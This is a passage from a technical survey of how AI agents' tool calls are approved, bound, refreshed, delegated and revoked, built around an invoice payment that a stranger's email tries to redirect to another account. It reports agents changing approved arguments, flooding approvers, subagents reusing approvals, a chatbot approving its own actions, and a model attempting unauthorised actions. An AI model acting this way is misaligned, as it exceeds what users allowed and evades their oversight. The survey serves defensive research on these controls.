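4. The user's phone loads the card directly from the gateway. If the user accepts, the phone verifies who they are and signs a challenge with a passkey, a private key held on the phone.
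5. The gateway verifies the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
6. The agent returns with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored descriptor.

```
h          =  SHA-256(Δ in standard form)
challenge  =  SHA-256(protocol tag, h, approval identifier, nonce, grant digest)
```

The nonce is a value that the gateway uses only once. The grant digest is empty unless the user also approves similar future actions.

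Step 6 protects the payment because the gateway pays the stored £1,840 to 4471, regardless of what the agent now sends. If the agent resubmits the payment with £2,840, the new digest doesn't match h and nothing runs. The standard form matters too, because two programs could otherwise read the same call differently. The gateway converts email addresses to lower case, resolves file paths, rejects arguments that the tool doesn't declare, and allows at most one amount per call.

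Kodathala and colleagues derive the design from seven properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1, agent independence | The agent can't read, forge, answer, cover or replay the approval |
| P2, effect binding | The action that runs has the digest that the user's device signed |
| P3, freshness and single use | Each approval has a nonce and an expiry time and causes at most one execution |
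| P4, trusted rendering | Trusted code computes the card from Δ, except for one region labelled as the agent's explanation, and different descriptors produce different cards |
| P5, non-repudiation | Anyone with the user's public key can verify that the user's device signed h |
| P6, scope integrity | An approval for future actions covers only those that match every approved argument, apart from fields it explicitly leaves open within a limit |
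| P7, flood resistance | The agent can't obtain an approval by sending many requests |

"Freshness" in P3 means that the approval is unexpired and unused. None of the seven properties requires the facts behind the approval to still be true.

### What the proofs cover

Kodathala and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that either proves a property of a security protocol or finds an attack on it. The model allows any number of sessions. The agent is the adversary, which chooses every call and explanation and sees everything the gateway returns.

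The analysis contains 53 lemmas, or individual claims, about seven models: ASU, four weaker designs, ASU without single use, and ASU with a shared key in place of the passkey. Tamarin returned the expected verdict on all 53. For many, that verdict was an attack, so the total is not a count of guarantees about ASU.

The main guarantees depend on three hypotheses:

- **H1:** The user decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
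- **H2:** Only the holder of the device can register a user's first passkey.
- **H3:** The page displays the card that matches the challenge the device signs.

| What Tamarin proved about ASU | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| An action runs only if the user approved that action beforehand | H1, H2, H3 |
| An action runs only if the user's device signed its digest | H2 |
| An approval causes at most one execution | None |
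| An outside judge accepts a receipt only if the user's device signed exactly what it records | H2 |
| An outside judge accepts a receipt only if the user approved the action | H1, H2, H3 |
| A payment under a grant for similar actions never exceeds the approved amount | H1, H2, H3 |

Tamarin finds an attack if any one of the hypotheses is removed. Without H1, for example, the user can read "send 5 to alice" in the agent's explanation and approve a descriptor that pays 500 to someone else. The signature is still genuine, so a receipt proves which action the device signed but not what the user understood. H3 is also a substantial assumption, because a passkey device signs the challenge without displaying it.

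The model omits nonces and expiry times because each approval's unique identifier already prevents reuse. The proofs therefore rule out using an approval twice, but not using it late.

The results of scripted tests matched the proofs. When an approval covered a whole session instead of one action, changing the arguments afterwards or reusing the approval succeeded every time. Neither attack succeeded against ASU.

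### How current frameworks bind approvals

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten runtimes, the software frameworks that developers use to run agents. Some have more than one approval mechanism, and one has none. They could measure binding in eight mechanisms by trying to change an action after it was approved but before it ran. A mechanism failed if the documented function for resuming a paused run allowed the change, was partial if only write access to the run's saved state did, and passed if neither did.

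| Result | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Passed (3) | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval for running code, the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK |
| Partial (1) | Google ADK |
| Failed (4) | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's check before each tool call |

CrewAI's failure was of low severity: a later piece of the developer's own code could alter arguments that an earlier piece had approved.

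In five mechanisms, an approval worked only once during a normal run but worked again after someone restored an earlier saved state, because restoring that state erased the record that the approval had been used. The audit covers the frameworks' documented defaults in particular versions, and a developer can add the missing checks.

The researchers could measure flooding in seven mechanisms, none of which limited the number of requests within a run. ASU does limit them, by showing one pending card per session, allowing six calls a minute and locking the agent out after three refusals. Against a simulated approver, flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, compared with every trial when the limits were off. The simulated approver misses differences at assumed rates, such as 0.2 for a small change in an email address. At that rate, an attack with three chances succeeds with probability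 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. Limits reduce the number of chances, but binding an approval to one action and one moment doesn't stop a request that the approver accepts by mistake.

### Microsoft's action-bound approvals

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit specifies a similar protocol in a design document called ADR 0030. Kodathala and colleagues ran its implementation and judged it the strongest of the other developers' designs they tested.

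| | Agent Step-Up | Microsoft's design |
|---|---|---|
| Digest covers the whole action | Yes | Yes |
| Approval works once | Yes | Yes |
| Approver signs the action | Yes, with a passkey | No |
| Approval happens away from the agent's machine | Yes | Depends on the application |
| Trusted code builds the card | Yes | Depends on the application |
| Limits on pending requests | Yes | Depends on the application; the module opened 50 without objection |

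Microsoft's design rejected an action whose arguments had changed after approval, and it doesn't accept a language model's output as a human approval. The one flaw in its digests was that three of five sample decimal numbers would produce a different digest in a checker written in another programming language. This mismatch could block a valid payment but wouldn't release a false one.

The missing signature matters mainly in a dispute. If the user denies approving the payment to 4471, an ASU receipt lets a bank or court check the claim without trusting the firm's logs. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual IETF draft and not an adopted standard, aims to provide the same kind of portable record.

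### When the same action becomes wrong

Binding an approval to one exact payment ensures that the user approved the payment being made, but that payment may no longer be right by the time it goes out. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an insurance agent that can settle a claim on its own only if the payout is under $5,000. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the insurer pays, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the claim now needs a senior reviewer, so the insurer shouldn't rely on the earlier approval to pay it.

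Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, produced a failure of this kind in a running system. One session of a coding agent asked to overwrite a file and waited for its approval to take effect. Meanwhile, a second session, with its own approval, saved a newer version. Before carrying out the first session's write, the software checked the requester, the file, the operation and the version of the permissions. All four were correct, so it overwrote the newer version. Nobody had revoked the approval or altered the action, and no malicious text was involved.

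The remedy was to record the file's revision number in the approval and compare it with the live file just before writing. In a separate controlled test, this check blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites. The paper generalises it into a rule for the moment t when a component relies on an approval:

```
valid at t   ⟺   every required condition holds at t
```

An approval must have at least one condition, so that it never counts as valid merely because nothing was checked. If the system can't establish that every condition holds, it should refuse. The file example needs only one condition, because the revision number changes whenever the file does. A payment needs more than one, because no single number changes with everything relevant to it.

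### Estimating how long an approval stays valid

Sometimes a system can't recheck the facts quickly enough, or at all. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how soon approvals expire in five simulated control systems, including a sensor network and a service that assigns jobs to servers. A deterministic checker judged each proposed action in its original context, then judged the same action eight simulation steps later. Depending on the system, 3.4% to 24.7% of the actions that were acceptable at first had become unacceptable.

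Their remedy estimates a validity horizon for each approval from one measured quantity z and the limit θ that z must not cross:

```
margin      =  distance from z to θ, on the safe side
volatility  =  0.1 × latest change in z  +  0.9 × previous volatility
horizon     =  margin / volatility        (up to a fixed maximum)
```

An action runs only if the approval is no older than the horizon. For the Northwind payment, z could be the firm's bank balance. Suppose the balance on Monday is £3,040 and typically moves by £300 a day:

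```
margin   =  £3,040 − £1,840  =  £1,200
horizon  =  1,200 / 300      =  4 days
```

The approval would last only until Friday. But if £2,000 of rent leaves the account on Thursday, only £1,040 remains and the payment fails. The estimate assumes the future will resemble the recent past, so it is not a guarantee.

In the simulations, the horizon reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. The researchers compared its effect on reward with that of a fixed deadline only in the sensor network. The network's average reward, where higher is better, was −960 both with no check and with the horizon, but −1,200 with the fixed deadline, which rejected old approvals whether or not conditions had changed.

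Age alone was also a poor guide in other ways. In two of the five systems, the checker's verdict had changed after a single step in nearly half of all cases, and waiting longer made little difference, so a shorter deadline would not have helped much.

The simulations had no attacker, and each used a quantity that can be measured continuously, whereas ownership of account 4471 has no margin or volatility. Shraga and colleagues also propose a more general "freshness contract", which does carry over to payments. Under it, an approval records the context and action that someone checked, the time of the observation, a rule for expiry or rechecking, and what to do if the approval has lapsed. If approval of the invoice lapsed, the agent could hold the payment and ask the user.

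### ZeroGate's prepared approvals

*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) separates the careful review of an action from a quick check at its release. An issuer reviews the exact action in advance and signs a pass that works once and soon expires. At release, a trusted adapter rebuilds the description of the action from the request it is about to send, rather than copying the description in the pass. A gate compares the two and checks the signature, the expiry time and its stored record of current policy. It then marks the pass's nonce as used and records its decision in one database transaction. The request goes out only after the database has saved both.

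An early version checked the time before waiting for access to the database, so a pass could expire during the wait and still be accepted. Wang moved the time check to after the wait.

Wang also states what such a gate would have to guarantee:

```
the gate releases the action at time t
    ⟹   a full review at time t would also allow it
```

The implication goes only one way, so the gate may refuse actions that a full review would allow. It holds under six conditions, listed below as they apply to the Northwind payment.

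| Condition | Meaning for the payment |
|---|---|
| A1, sound approval | The issuer signed only after establishing that the payment was allowed, and nobody can forge the pass |
| A2, complete dependencies | The pass accounts for every fact whose change could reverse the decision |
| A3, faithful observation | The adapter describes the request that it really sends |
| A4, current evidence | The facts that the gate checks on Friday are Friday's facts |
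| A5, sound remaining checks | Missing evidence about identity, time or budget leads to a refusal |
| A6, atomic release | Using up the nonce and recording the decision happen together or not at all |

The software can enforce A6 within one database, but two offices with separate databases can each accept a copy of the same pass. A2 depends on whoever writes the policy. If they leave out the possibility that an invoice has already been paid, no later check will test for it.

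A4 is the hardest. The gate compares a digest in the pass with one in its own database, so a match shows only that the two records agree. If nobody has updated the database since Monday, the digests will still match on Friday, however much has changed. Wang states explicitly that the implementation doesn't supply A4 for facts in the outside world.

The experiments mostly measured speed. In 4,800 writes to cloud storage, the final check took about 10 or 11 milliseconds for 95% of actions when the pass was prepared in advance, compared with 25 to 334 milliseconds when the review took place at release. The whole process took longer on average because prepared passes had to wait. The passes were valid for five minutes, so the study offers no direct evidence about an approval that has to last from Monday to Friday.

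### Payments with an unknown outcome

Single-use approvals create a problem when an action fails partway through. Suppose the gate uses up the approval on Friday, sends the payment, and loses its connection before the bank replies. Retrying might pay Northwind twice, while giving up might leave the invoice unpaid.

EffectMatch, a system by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, handles this by keeping a lasting record of each attempt. It ties an approval to the state of the task, the current revision of the plan, an expiry time and a single occurrence. If someone blocks the vendor after the approval, the task state no longer matches and the payment can't start. Just before the payment goes out, the system claims the occurrence, which stays claimed even if the program crashes. It then compares the approved changes, A, with the changes that actually happened, E:

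```
exact           E is completely known   and   E = A
diverged        E is completely known   and   E ≠ A
indeterminate   E is not completely known
```

If the reply to a payment request is lost, it is unclear whether the payment went through. EffectMatch then stops automatic retries and any work that depends on the payment until someone finds out what happened. When it can hold a change open, as in a database, it can also undo the change before it becomes permanent if the result differs from what was approved. In one example, the approved change marks an invoice as paid, but the database also creates a notification that nobody approved, so EffectMatch cancels both.

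In tests on 12 business tasks, EffectMatch accepted every correct run and rejected the wrong outcome in all 39 combinations of task and fault. The tests compared each outcome with a specification written beforehand, so they don't show whether the approved outcome was a good idea.

### Changes in the agent or its task

The agent the user dealt with on Monday may have a different model, new tools or new instructions in memory by the time it makes the payment on Friday. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) use the term "authorization continuity" for the problem of deciding when an existing grant of authority remains valid after such a change. They list six kinds of change that can make a grant stale.

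| What changes | Example for an agent that handles invoices |
|---|---|
| Control state | The developer switches to another model, or the agent saves a new rule in memory |
| Capability | The agent gains access to a second bank account |
| Delegation | The agent starts passing payments to a subagent |
| Task phase | The agent moves from drafting payments to sending them |
| Trust context | Text from a supplier's email becomes a lasting instruction |
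| Enforcement | Someone weakens the approval policy or turns off logging |

A change of phase is the easiest change to miss because the model, tools and instructions can all stay the same, so a check for new software alone would not detect it.

In their model, a grant sets two limits when the user issues it. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that the grant allows for. The effect ceiling, B, is the set of all effects that it could ever permit. At time t, the agent's active authority, Pₜ, is whatever part of B is currently switched on:

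```
Pₜ  =  proposed authority  ∩  B

action a may run only if
    every change since the grant is in the transition envelope
    and the effects that a requests are in Pₜ
```

The action must also satisfy any limits on budget, delegation, goal or phase. If a change falls outside the envelope, the system suspends the grant before the next consequential action, even if that action is well below the ceiling. Suppose the user allows the agent to pay suppliers up to £2,000, but the envelope doesn't include a change of model. If the model changes, the agent can't send even £10 without a new grant.

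Active authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only if evidence justifies it, and never beyond the ceiling B. A record of fifty correct payments might justify raising the active limit from £500 to £2,000, but not to £3,000, which is above B. The ceiling has to be fixed because the agent produces much of the evidence and benefits from it.

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can produce effects beyond the ceilings users set. The proof assumes that an external monitor, which the agent can't modify, sees every consequential action, and that each tool does no more than its request indicates. The second assumption would fail if an update made `pay` also send the supplier the firm's bank statement. The paper contains no measurements, so it is unclear how often harmless changes would suspend a grant. A strict envelope would bring back the constant prompts that grants are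 meant to avoid.

The more an approval leaves open, the more a changed agent can affect. If the gateway executes a stored descriptor, the account and amount are already fixed, so the agent can affect only whether and when it requests the payment. A standing grant, such as permission to pay any supplier, leaves it far more influence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that retained approvals raised attack success on AgentDojo by up to 35.1 percentage points.

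### Monday's approval on Friday

Before releasing the payment to Northwind, the gate should recheck the following facts.

| Fact to recheck on Friday | Where to check it | A change that the check would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Account, amount and reference | The stored descriptor | The agent submits £2,840 |
| The approval is unused | The gate's database | The agent submits the payment twice |
| The invoice is unpaid | The firm's ledger | A colleague paid it on Wednesday |
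| Northwind's status and account | The supplier records | Someone blocked the supplier after a fraud warning |
| Spending limits and the user's authority | The current policy | The firm lowered the user's limit to £1,500 |
| The balance | The bank | The rent left too little money |
| The agent and its task | The runtime's own log | The agent saved an instruction from an email |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse. A nonce prevents the agent from using an approval twice, but it doesn't prevent the agent from paying a debt that someone else has already paid. If the colleague paid through the bank's website, Monday's approval is still unused, so the nonce check would pass and the debt could be paid a second time.

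After the user updates Northwind's account in the supplier records on Monday, the approval should also include that record's revision number. Any later edit to the record would then block the payment, just as a new file revision blocks a write based on an older one.

The rechecks should use these sources and not the inbox. Suppose an email arrives on Thursday stating that Northwind has moved again, to account 9058. The email shouldn't alter the stored payment. It shouldn't suspend the approval either, because then any stranger could send an email to delay the firm's payments and influence when the user has to decide again. The gate can show the user the email as a warning while still relying on the supplier record.

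If a fact has changed, the gate should hold the payment and show the user a card that states the change, such as "a colleague paid this invoice on Wednesday". The user can't judge the change if the card only repeats Monday's question.

An expiry time can't replace these checks. If the approval expires at midnight on Friday, every change in the table can happen while it is still valid. If it expires on Tuesday, the user has to approve the payment again on Friday and may well do so from memory, without calling Northwind.

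Expiry also doesn't help when an approval was wrong from the start, because rechecking can detect a relevant change but can't supply evidence that the original approval lacked. If the user had approved 4471 on Monday without calling anyone, and had copied the number into the supplier records, every check on Friday would pass.

An expiry time is still useful for facts that no software can look up. What Northwind's employee told the user by telephone isn't in any database, so the gate can't detect a mistake by the employee. An expiry time at least limits how long the firm relies on that call. It also cancels approvals that everyone has forgotten.

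A short gap remains even after the best recheck, because the bank acts slightly later than the gate. A colleague could pay the invoice in those few seconds. Only the bank can close that gap, for example by refusing a second payment with the same unique invoice identifier.

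## How far one approval reaches into nested calls and later actions

An approved call often starts other calls. A payment tool may request a rate from a currency service, a test command may run scripts, and an agent may hand part of its work to a subagent (a second agent with its own conversation). The user approved the outer call and may never see the nested ones. Whether the approval covers the nested calls depends on what authority they inherit.

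### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

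The compiler had used its own authority for the user's purpose. It had authority from both the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare first added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. A user without access to the billing file can't give the compiler a capability for it, so the compiler can't overwrite the file on that user's behalf.

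An agent that pays account 4471 because an email asked it to is a confused deputy, since it uses the user's authority to pay an account chosen by a stranger. Approval should prevent this by having the user agree to pay that account. But the problem returns if the approved call passes the user's authority to a script or subagent that uses it for something the user never considered. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that delegation in agent workflows is often implicit, so there may be no point at which anyone decides how much authority to pass on.

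### Inadmissible calls and excess effects

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, separates two ways in which an agent can exceed an approval. A grant G records what the user approved, and c is a call that the agent later makes:

```
grant G:   the scope and tool approved, and the principal,
           agent and session the approval came from
call c:    the tool and its arguments, and the agent and
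           session making the call

inadmissible call:   D_G(c) is false
excess effects:      D_G(c) is true,  but  E(c, σ) ⊈ Perm_G(c)
```

The principal is the person who gave the approval, and the scope is an exact command or a pattern. D_G(c) is true if the call c fits the grant G. E(c, σ) is everything the call does when the computer is in state σ, including the effects of any programs it starts. Perm_G(c) is the set of effects that the text of the grant allows.

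If a subagent reuses the main agent's approval, its call is inadmissible because its `agent_id` differs from the one in the grant. If an approved command changes a file the user never heard of, the call fits the grant but has excess effects. Wang calls both cases "approval laundering", even when no attacker is involved, so the term covers more than cases where an attacker's choice passes through an approval gate.

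The definitions depend on what an approval permits, and Wang decided that separately for each test instead of asking users. By default, an approval covers only the agent and session present when the user gave it.

### A commit that included an extra file

Wang's main example involves git, a program that records versions of a project's files. A developer approves exactly this command:

```
git commit -m "wip"
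```

The project has a hook, a script that git runs automatically before each commit. It adds every changed file to the commit, including a file of scratch notes that the developer didn't mean to include. The agent runs the approved command exactly as written, and git commits the notes as well. The model hasn't misbehaved, and the request contained no malicious text.

Wang ran this scenario 20 times in Claude Code, and the notes ended up in the commit in nine runs (45%, 95% interval 26% to 66%). In eight of the nine, the agent used exactly the approved command. In the ninth, it added `&& git status`, which only displays information. In ten other runs, the agent tried a command that would have committed less, such as one that named only the source file, but Claude Code refused it because it didn't match the approved text.

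The 45% depends on how often the model happened to choose the exact command, so it isn't an estimate of how often hooks cause trouble in real projects.

### What Approval Token stopped

Wang built a defence called Approval Token. When the user approves something, a separate process computes a code from the grant with a secret key:

```
token  =  HMAC_k(principal, agent_id, session_id, tool,
                 SHA-256(arguments), scope, expiry)
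```

Before each call, a checker recomputes the code from the call's own details and looks for a matching token. An early design left `agent_id` and `session_id` out of those details, so a subagent's call would have produced the same code as the main agent's, and a token for one would have matched the other.

Wang tested the defence by replaying recorded runs through the checker:

| What the user had approved | What happened | Without the token | With the token |
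|---|---|---|---|
| The main agent running one script | A subagent ran it | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| A rule marked as coming from an earlier session | A new session used it | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| One exact commit | A hook added another file | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Test commands that fit a pattern | The tests read a file the pattern doesn't name | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| A command that reads files | A different program with the same name changed a file | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
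| Fetching pages from one website | The agent tried another tool to reach the network | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

Six further live runs, three with a subagent and three with a new session, gave the same result as the replay. The checker blocked every attempt, and none of the six runs finished its task. Wang didn't test whether the checker would allow a subagent that had received its own approval.

The first two rows are weaker evidence of a fault than they appear. In the subagent test, the prompt told the main agent to delegate that exact script, so many users would think their approval covered the subagent. In the session test, Wang gave the token an invented earlier session rather than reusing an approval from a real one. Claude Code also deliberately saves "don't ask again" rules for later sessions. The results show that Claude Code doesn't check which agent or session received an approval,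 and that a token can add this check.

The prototype also keeps its secret key in a file that the agent's user account can read. A deployed version would have to store the key where the agent cannot access it.

### Why a check of the call can't catch its side effects

The one commit that the token blocked was the run with `&& git status`, because the text no longer matched exactly. It could not have blocked the other eight. Consider the same call on two computers:

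```
no hook:     git commit -m "wip"   →   commits the source file
with hook:   git commit -m "wip"   →   commits the source file and the notes
```

Every field of the call is the same in both cases, so any check that reads only those fields must allow both or deny both. Allowing both lets the notes through on the second computer, while denying both blocks a harmless commit on the first. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because the token already correctly proves that the user approved this command.

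Checking whether the computer has changed since the approval wouldn't help here either, because the hook was there before the user approved anything. Wang suggests examining hooks and build scripts before asking for approval, but hasn't tested this. Claude Code does part of this, according to Anthropic's documentation. It asks before running git in a newly entered directory, because git can run that directory's hooks.

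The same documentation recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, regardless of the command's text. A sandbox could stop a test script from reading a file outside the project. It wouldn't stop the hook, because git needs access to the project's files, which include the notes. For a commit, a gate could instead list the files in the finished commit and undo it if the user didn't approve all of them. This wouldn't work for a bank transfer, which can't be undone in the same way.

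### Five scopes for an approval

Designers can set the scope of an approval at several levels. The last column lists what a subagent, script or further tool could reasonably inherit at each level.

| Scope | What the approval covers | What a nested call may inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact call | One call with every argument fixed | Nothing, so each further call with consequences needs its own approval |
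| Value and tool | One value, in any call to a named tool | That value for that tool, but no approval of the other arguments |
| Argument pattern with limits | Any call to a tool whose arguments fit the pattern | The same tool within the same pattern, with spending counted against the same total |
| Whole plan | The steps and resources of one task | The resources for its own step, until that step ends |
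| Standing grant | Calls of one kind, in this task and later ones | Nothing, unless the user was told that subagents are included |

In PerMIT, for example, an endorsement applies to a specific value and tool together. At every level, inheriting permission to make a call does not make the call's result trusted.

An approval to run a tool is a decision about the call, made before anyone has seen the answer. The answer should therefore get its label from what produced it:

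```
label(result)  =  pc  ⊔  labels of the inputs  ⊔  label of the source
```

If the user approves a web search, the search results are still untrusted. A lookup in the supplier records returns a trusted account only if the query was trusted too, as it is when the agent looks up "Northwind", the name the user typed. If the agent takes the supplier name from the email instead, the account it gets back is untrusted, because the sender determined which record was looked up. Likewise, approving a plan with the step "find the account" doesn't endorse whatever account the agent finds.

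### What a subagent may inherit

Delegation rules usually allow authority only to shrink. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a grant lists its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may carry, the permitted operations, the places data may go, and how many more times the holder may delegate. A child grant can narrow these limits but not widen them. Purposes are names such as `invoices/northwind/lookup`, which lies within `invoices/northwind`. The check compares only the names, so it can't establish that the subagent is working for that purpose.

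In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a subagent's token keeps the parent's action and resource, while its budget, lifetime and remaining delegation depth can only shrink. *L3M* (2026) refuses a request that exceeds the parent's grant instead of trimming it. If a parent that may spend £2,000 requests £3,000 for a subagent, the subagent gets nothing. *L3M* proves that a subagent's authority stays within its parent's, but the proof does not apply once a person issues a new grant. A new human approval can therefore widen what a subagent may do, and it needs the same care as the original approval.

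Narrowing an agent's authority at each delegation doesn't by itself stop several subagents from each spending the full amount. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, reserves each subagent's limit out of the parent's remaining budget and also charges the subagent's spending to the parent. If the user allows £2,000 and the agent pays Northwind £1,840, the subagents have £160 left between them. The protocol sends every request for review to the human, and a parent agent can't approve its own subagent's request.

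An agent might also try to avoid a gate by passing a call to a subagent that needs no approval. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) rules this out by combining the requirements of every agent and service on the path:

```
approval needed on the path  =  h1 or h2 or … or hk
```

If any h is true, the action can't run without evidence of approval. To protect the Northwind payment, that evidence has to concern the payment itself. If the check also accepted an approval to start the subagent, the payment could run without the user having seen an account number.

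Current products don't always narrow authority when an agent starts subagents. Anthropic warns developers that subagents inherit the parent's mode if the parent skips permission checks, accepts edits automatically or leaves approvals to a classifier. A user's choice of such a mode for one agent therefore applies to every agent it starts.

### Plan approvals that close with each step

A plan-level approval can give an agent access that it needs only briefly. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built PORTICO, a monitor that withdraws such access when the step that justified it ends. Each task has a contract listing what the agent can use from the start, what it can request later, and which event closes each request. In one example, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another:

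1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the test command.
2. It asks to read some packaging notes. The contract doesn't include them, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It asks for the second file. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO issues temporary references for reading and editing it.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels those references.
5. The agent tries an old reference, and PORTICO refuses.

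After step 4, the file's name is still in the agent's conversation, but the name alone no longer gives access. This follows Hardy's remedy but adds a point at which access ends. To reopen the file, the agent needs a new trusted event, such as a human approval. Explaining why access would be useful is not enough.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the tasks equally well. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse access from steps that had closed, while the other system allowed all ten. These controlled tests are small, and they measure compliance with the written contract, so a system enforcing a contract that allows too much would still pass.

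*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) also ties permissions to the current task. A model proposes short-lived permissions based on the user's request, the workflow, the tool definitions and the environment, and software with fixed rules checks them before any action takes effect. Later sources can narrow the permissions but not widen them.

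### Standing grants in current products

A standing grant has no fixed end point. Claude Code's prompt for a test command offers "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing it saves a rule for future sessions anywhere in the same project. By contrast, approvals to edit files last only until the session ends.

Claude Code offers lasting approval only if the prompt can display everything the rule would allow. It also splits a compound command and checks each part, so permission for one command doesn't extend to another joined to it. These precautions make the text of the grant accurate, but the user still can't tell from it what `npm test` will run next month, after someone has edited the scripts it calls.

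*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those only between sessions. The commercial agents generally did better, with exceptions. For example, Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke a folder permission within the app for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. New sessions started without the permission, but reopened old sessions still had it.

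They also found that the chatbot Claude sometimes approved its own actions under the "Needs approval" setting. It created an email draft without asking and, when questioned, said it had inferred permission from the request. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

### Revocation along a chain of grants

Withdrawing a grant is harder once its holder has passed authority on. Suppose a firm's owner lets an accounts agent make payments, and the accounts agent passes that permission to a payment agent. In one version of the firm, the owner has also given the payment agent permission directly:

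```
firm A:   owner → accounts agent → payment agent

firm B:   owner → accounts agent → payment agent
          owner → payment agent
```

The accounts agent and the payment agent can both pay in both firms. If the owner revokes the accounts agent's permission, the payment agent should lose its permission in firm A but keep it in firm B. A list of who can currently pay is the same for both firms, so it can't determine whether the payment agent should keep its permission.

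Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, worked out what a system has to remember to handle every later grant and revocation correctly. They consider two rules:

- **Cascading:** when an agent loses its authority, the system deletes the grants it made.
- **Persistent:** the system keeps those grants, which have no effect while the agent lacks authority but work again if it regains it.

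Under the persistent rule, restoring the accounts agent in firm A would also restore the payment agent, without anyone deciding to. Anyone who approves the restoration should therefore see which dormant grants it would reactivate.

Their main theorem counts how many different histories the same list of permissions can hide. Take N agents in a chain, each authorised by the one before it and the first by the owner. Extra grants that skip down the chain don't change who can act, but each could matter after a revocation:

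```
possible extra grants    =  N(N − 1)/2
histories to distinguish ≥  2^(N(N − 1)/2)

N = 2:     1 extra grant,      2 histories   (firms A and B)
N = 10:   45 extra grants,     about 35 trillion histories
```

The proof shows that every extra grant can determine whether an agent can still act. The test is to revoke all the other grants to that agent, which can then act only if the extra grant exists. A system that hasn't stored whether the grant exists will therefore give the wrong answer in one of the two cases. For N = 10, a system that retains only half of the 45 bits of information will get at least 11% of such tests wrong on average, if each grant is equally likely to exist or not.

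A database can easily store 45 bits, so the theorem is mainly a reason not to have a language model keep a summary of its permissions. Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of cases like firms A and B, counting a pair as correct only if the model got both cases right. With the full history, GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs. With a summary of at most 256 tokens, it solved none, and no model could have, because the two cases in each pair had identical summaries.

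In another test, two open models updated their own record of permissions as events arrived. They solved 57 and 61 of 96 pairs, compared with 94 and 88 when given an exact record. Trusted software that keeps the record can also enforce it. In separate runs, a model attempted eight unauthorised actions each time. All eight took effect when the check was only advisory, and none did when a gate enforced it.

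Revoking an approval must also apply to work already in progress. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes subagents that keep running after someone stops their parent. It recommends passing the stop signal down to them and rechecking authority at every privileged action.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Even if every call stays within its grant, the calls together can produce something the user prohibited. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. In their example, the agent is allowed to read raw invoice rows, write files and email the auditor, but sending the auditor a file built from those rows breaks the user's instruction to share only totals.

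Their system records each tool call as it happens, along with the files it reads and writes. A new file inherits the history of everything that went into it:

```
history(new file)  ⊇  history(input 1) ∪ … ∪ history(input k)
```

This is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it. Before a call with consequences, a monitor compares the call's combined effect with the user's original restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". The approval screen quotes the restriction and states the consequence in one sentence, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The approver can open the events that sentence is based on.

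People still approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with this screen, compared with 29 of 80 when they saw the same facts in time order. Both groups approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

The monitor did better when it blocked calls by itself. With two small models as agents, it reduced the attacks that took effect from 52 to 6 of 120 for one and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other, but each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. In a separate test, the monitor caught 86% of cumulative violations, but only 60% without the links between files and 20% without any record of earlier steps. When some tool events were missing from the record, it caught 64%, and blocking every "unknown" call cut completion of harmless tasks to 77%.

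*AGENTCAP* uses a simpler rule: it refuses any permission that would complete a forbidden combination with those already held in the session. For example, a firm could forbid any session from both reading raw invoices and emailing outsiders. This requires no file history, but it would also stop an agent that had read the invoices from emailing outsiders only the totals.

### The Northwind invoice with a subagent and a currency tool

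Suppose Northwind's account takes euros. The agent calls a subagent to find the payee's account, calls a second tool to convert £1,840 to euros, and then proposes the payment.

The subagent needs to read only one supplier record, so it shouldn't be able to pay anyone or open the inbox. With those limits, it returns account 2093, which is trusted because both the query and the records are trusted. If it could also read the email, it might return 4471. Even a correct answer of 2093 would then be untrusted, because the model producing it had read a stranger's text.

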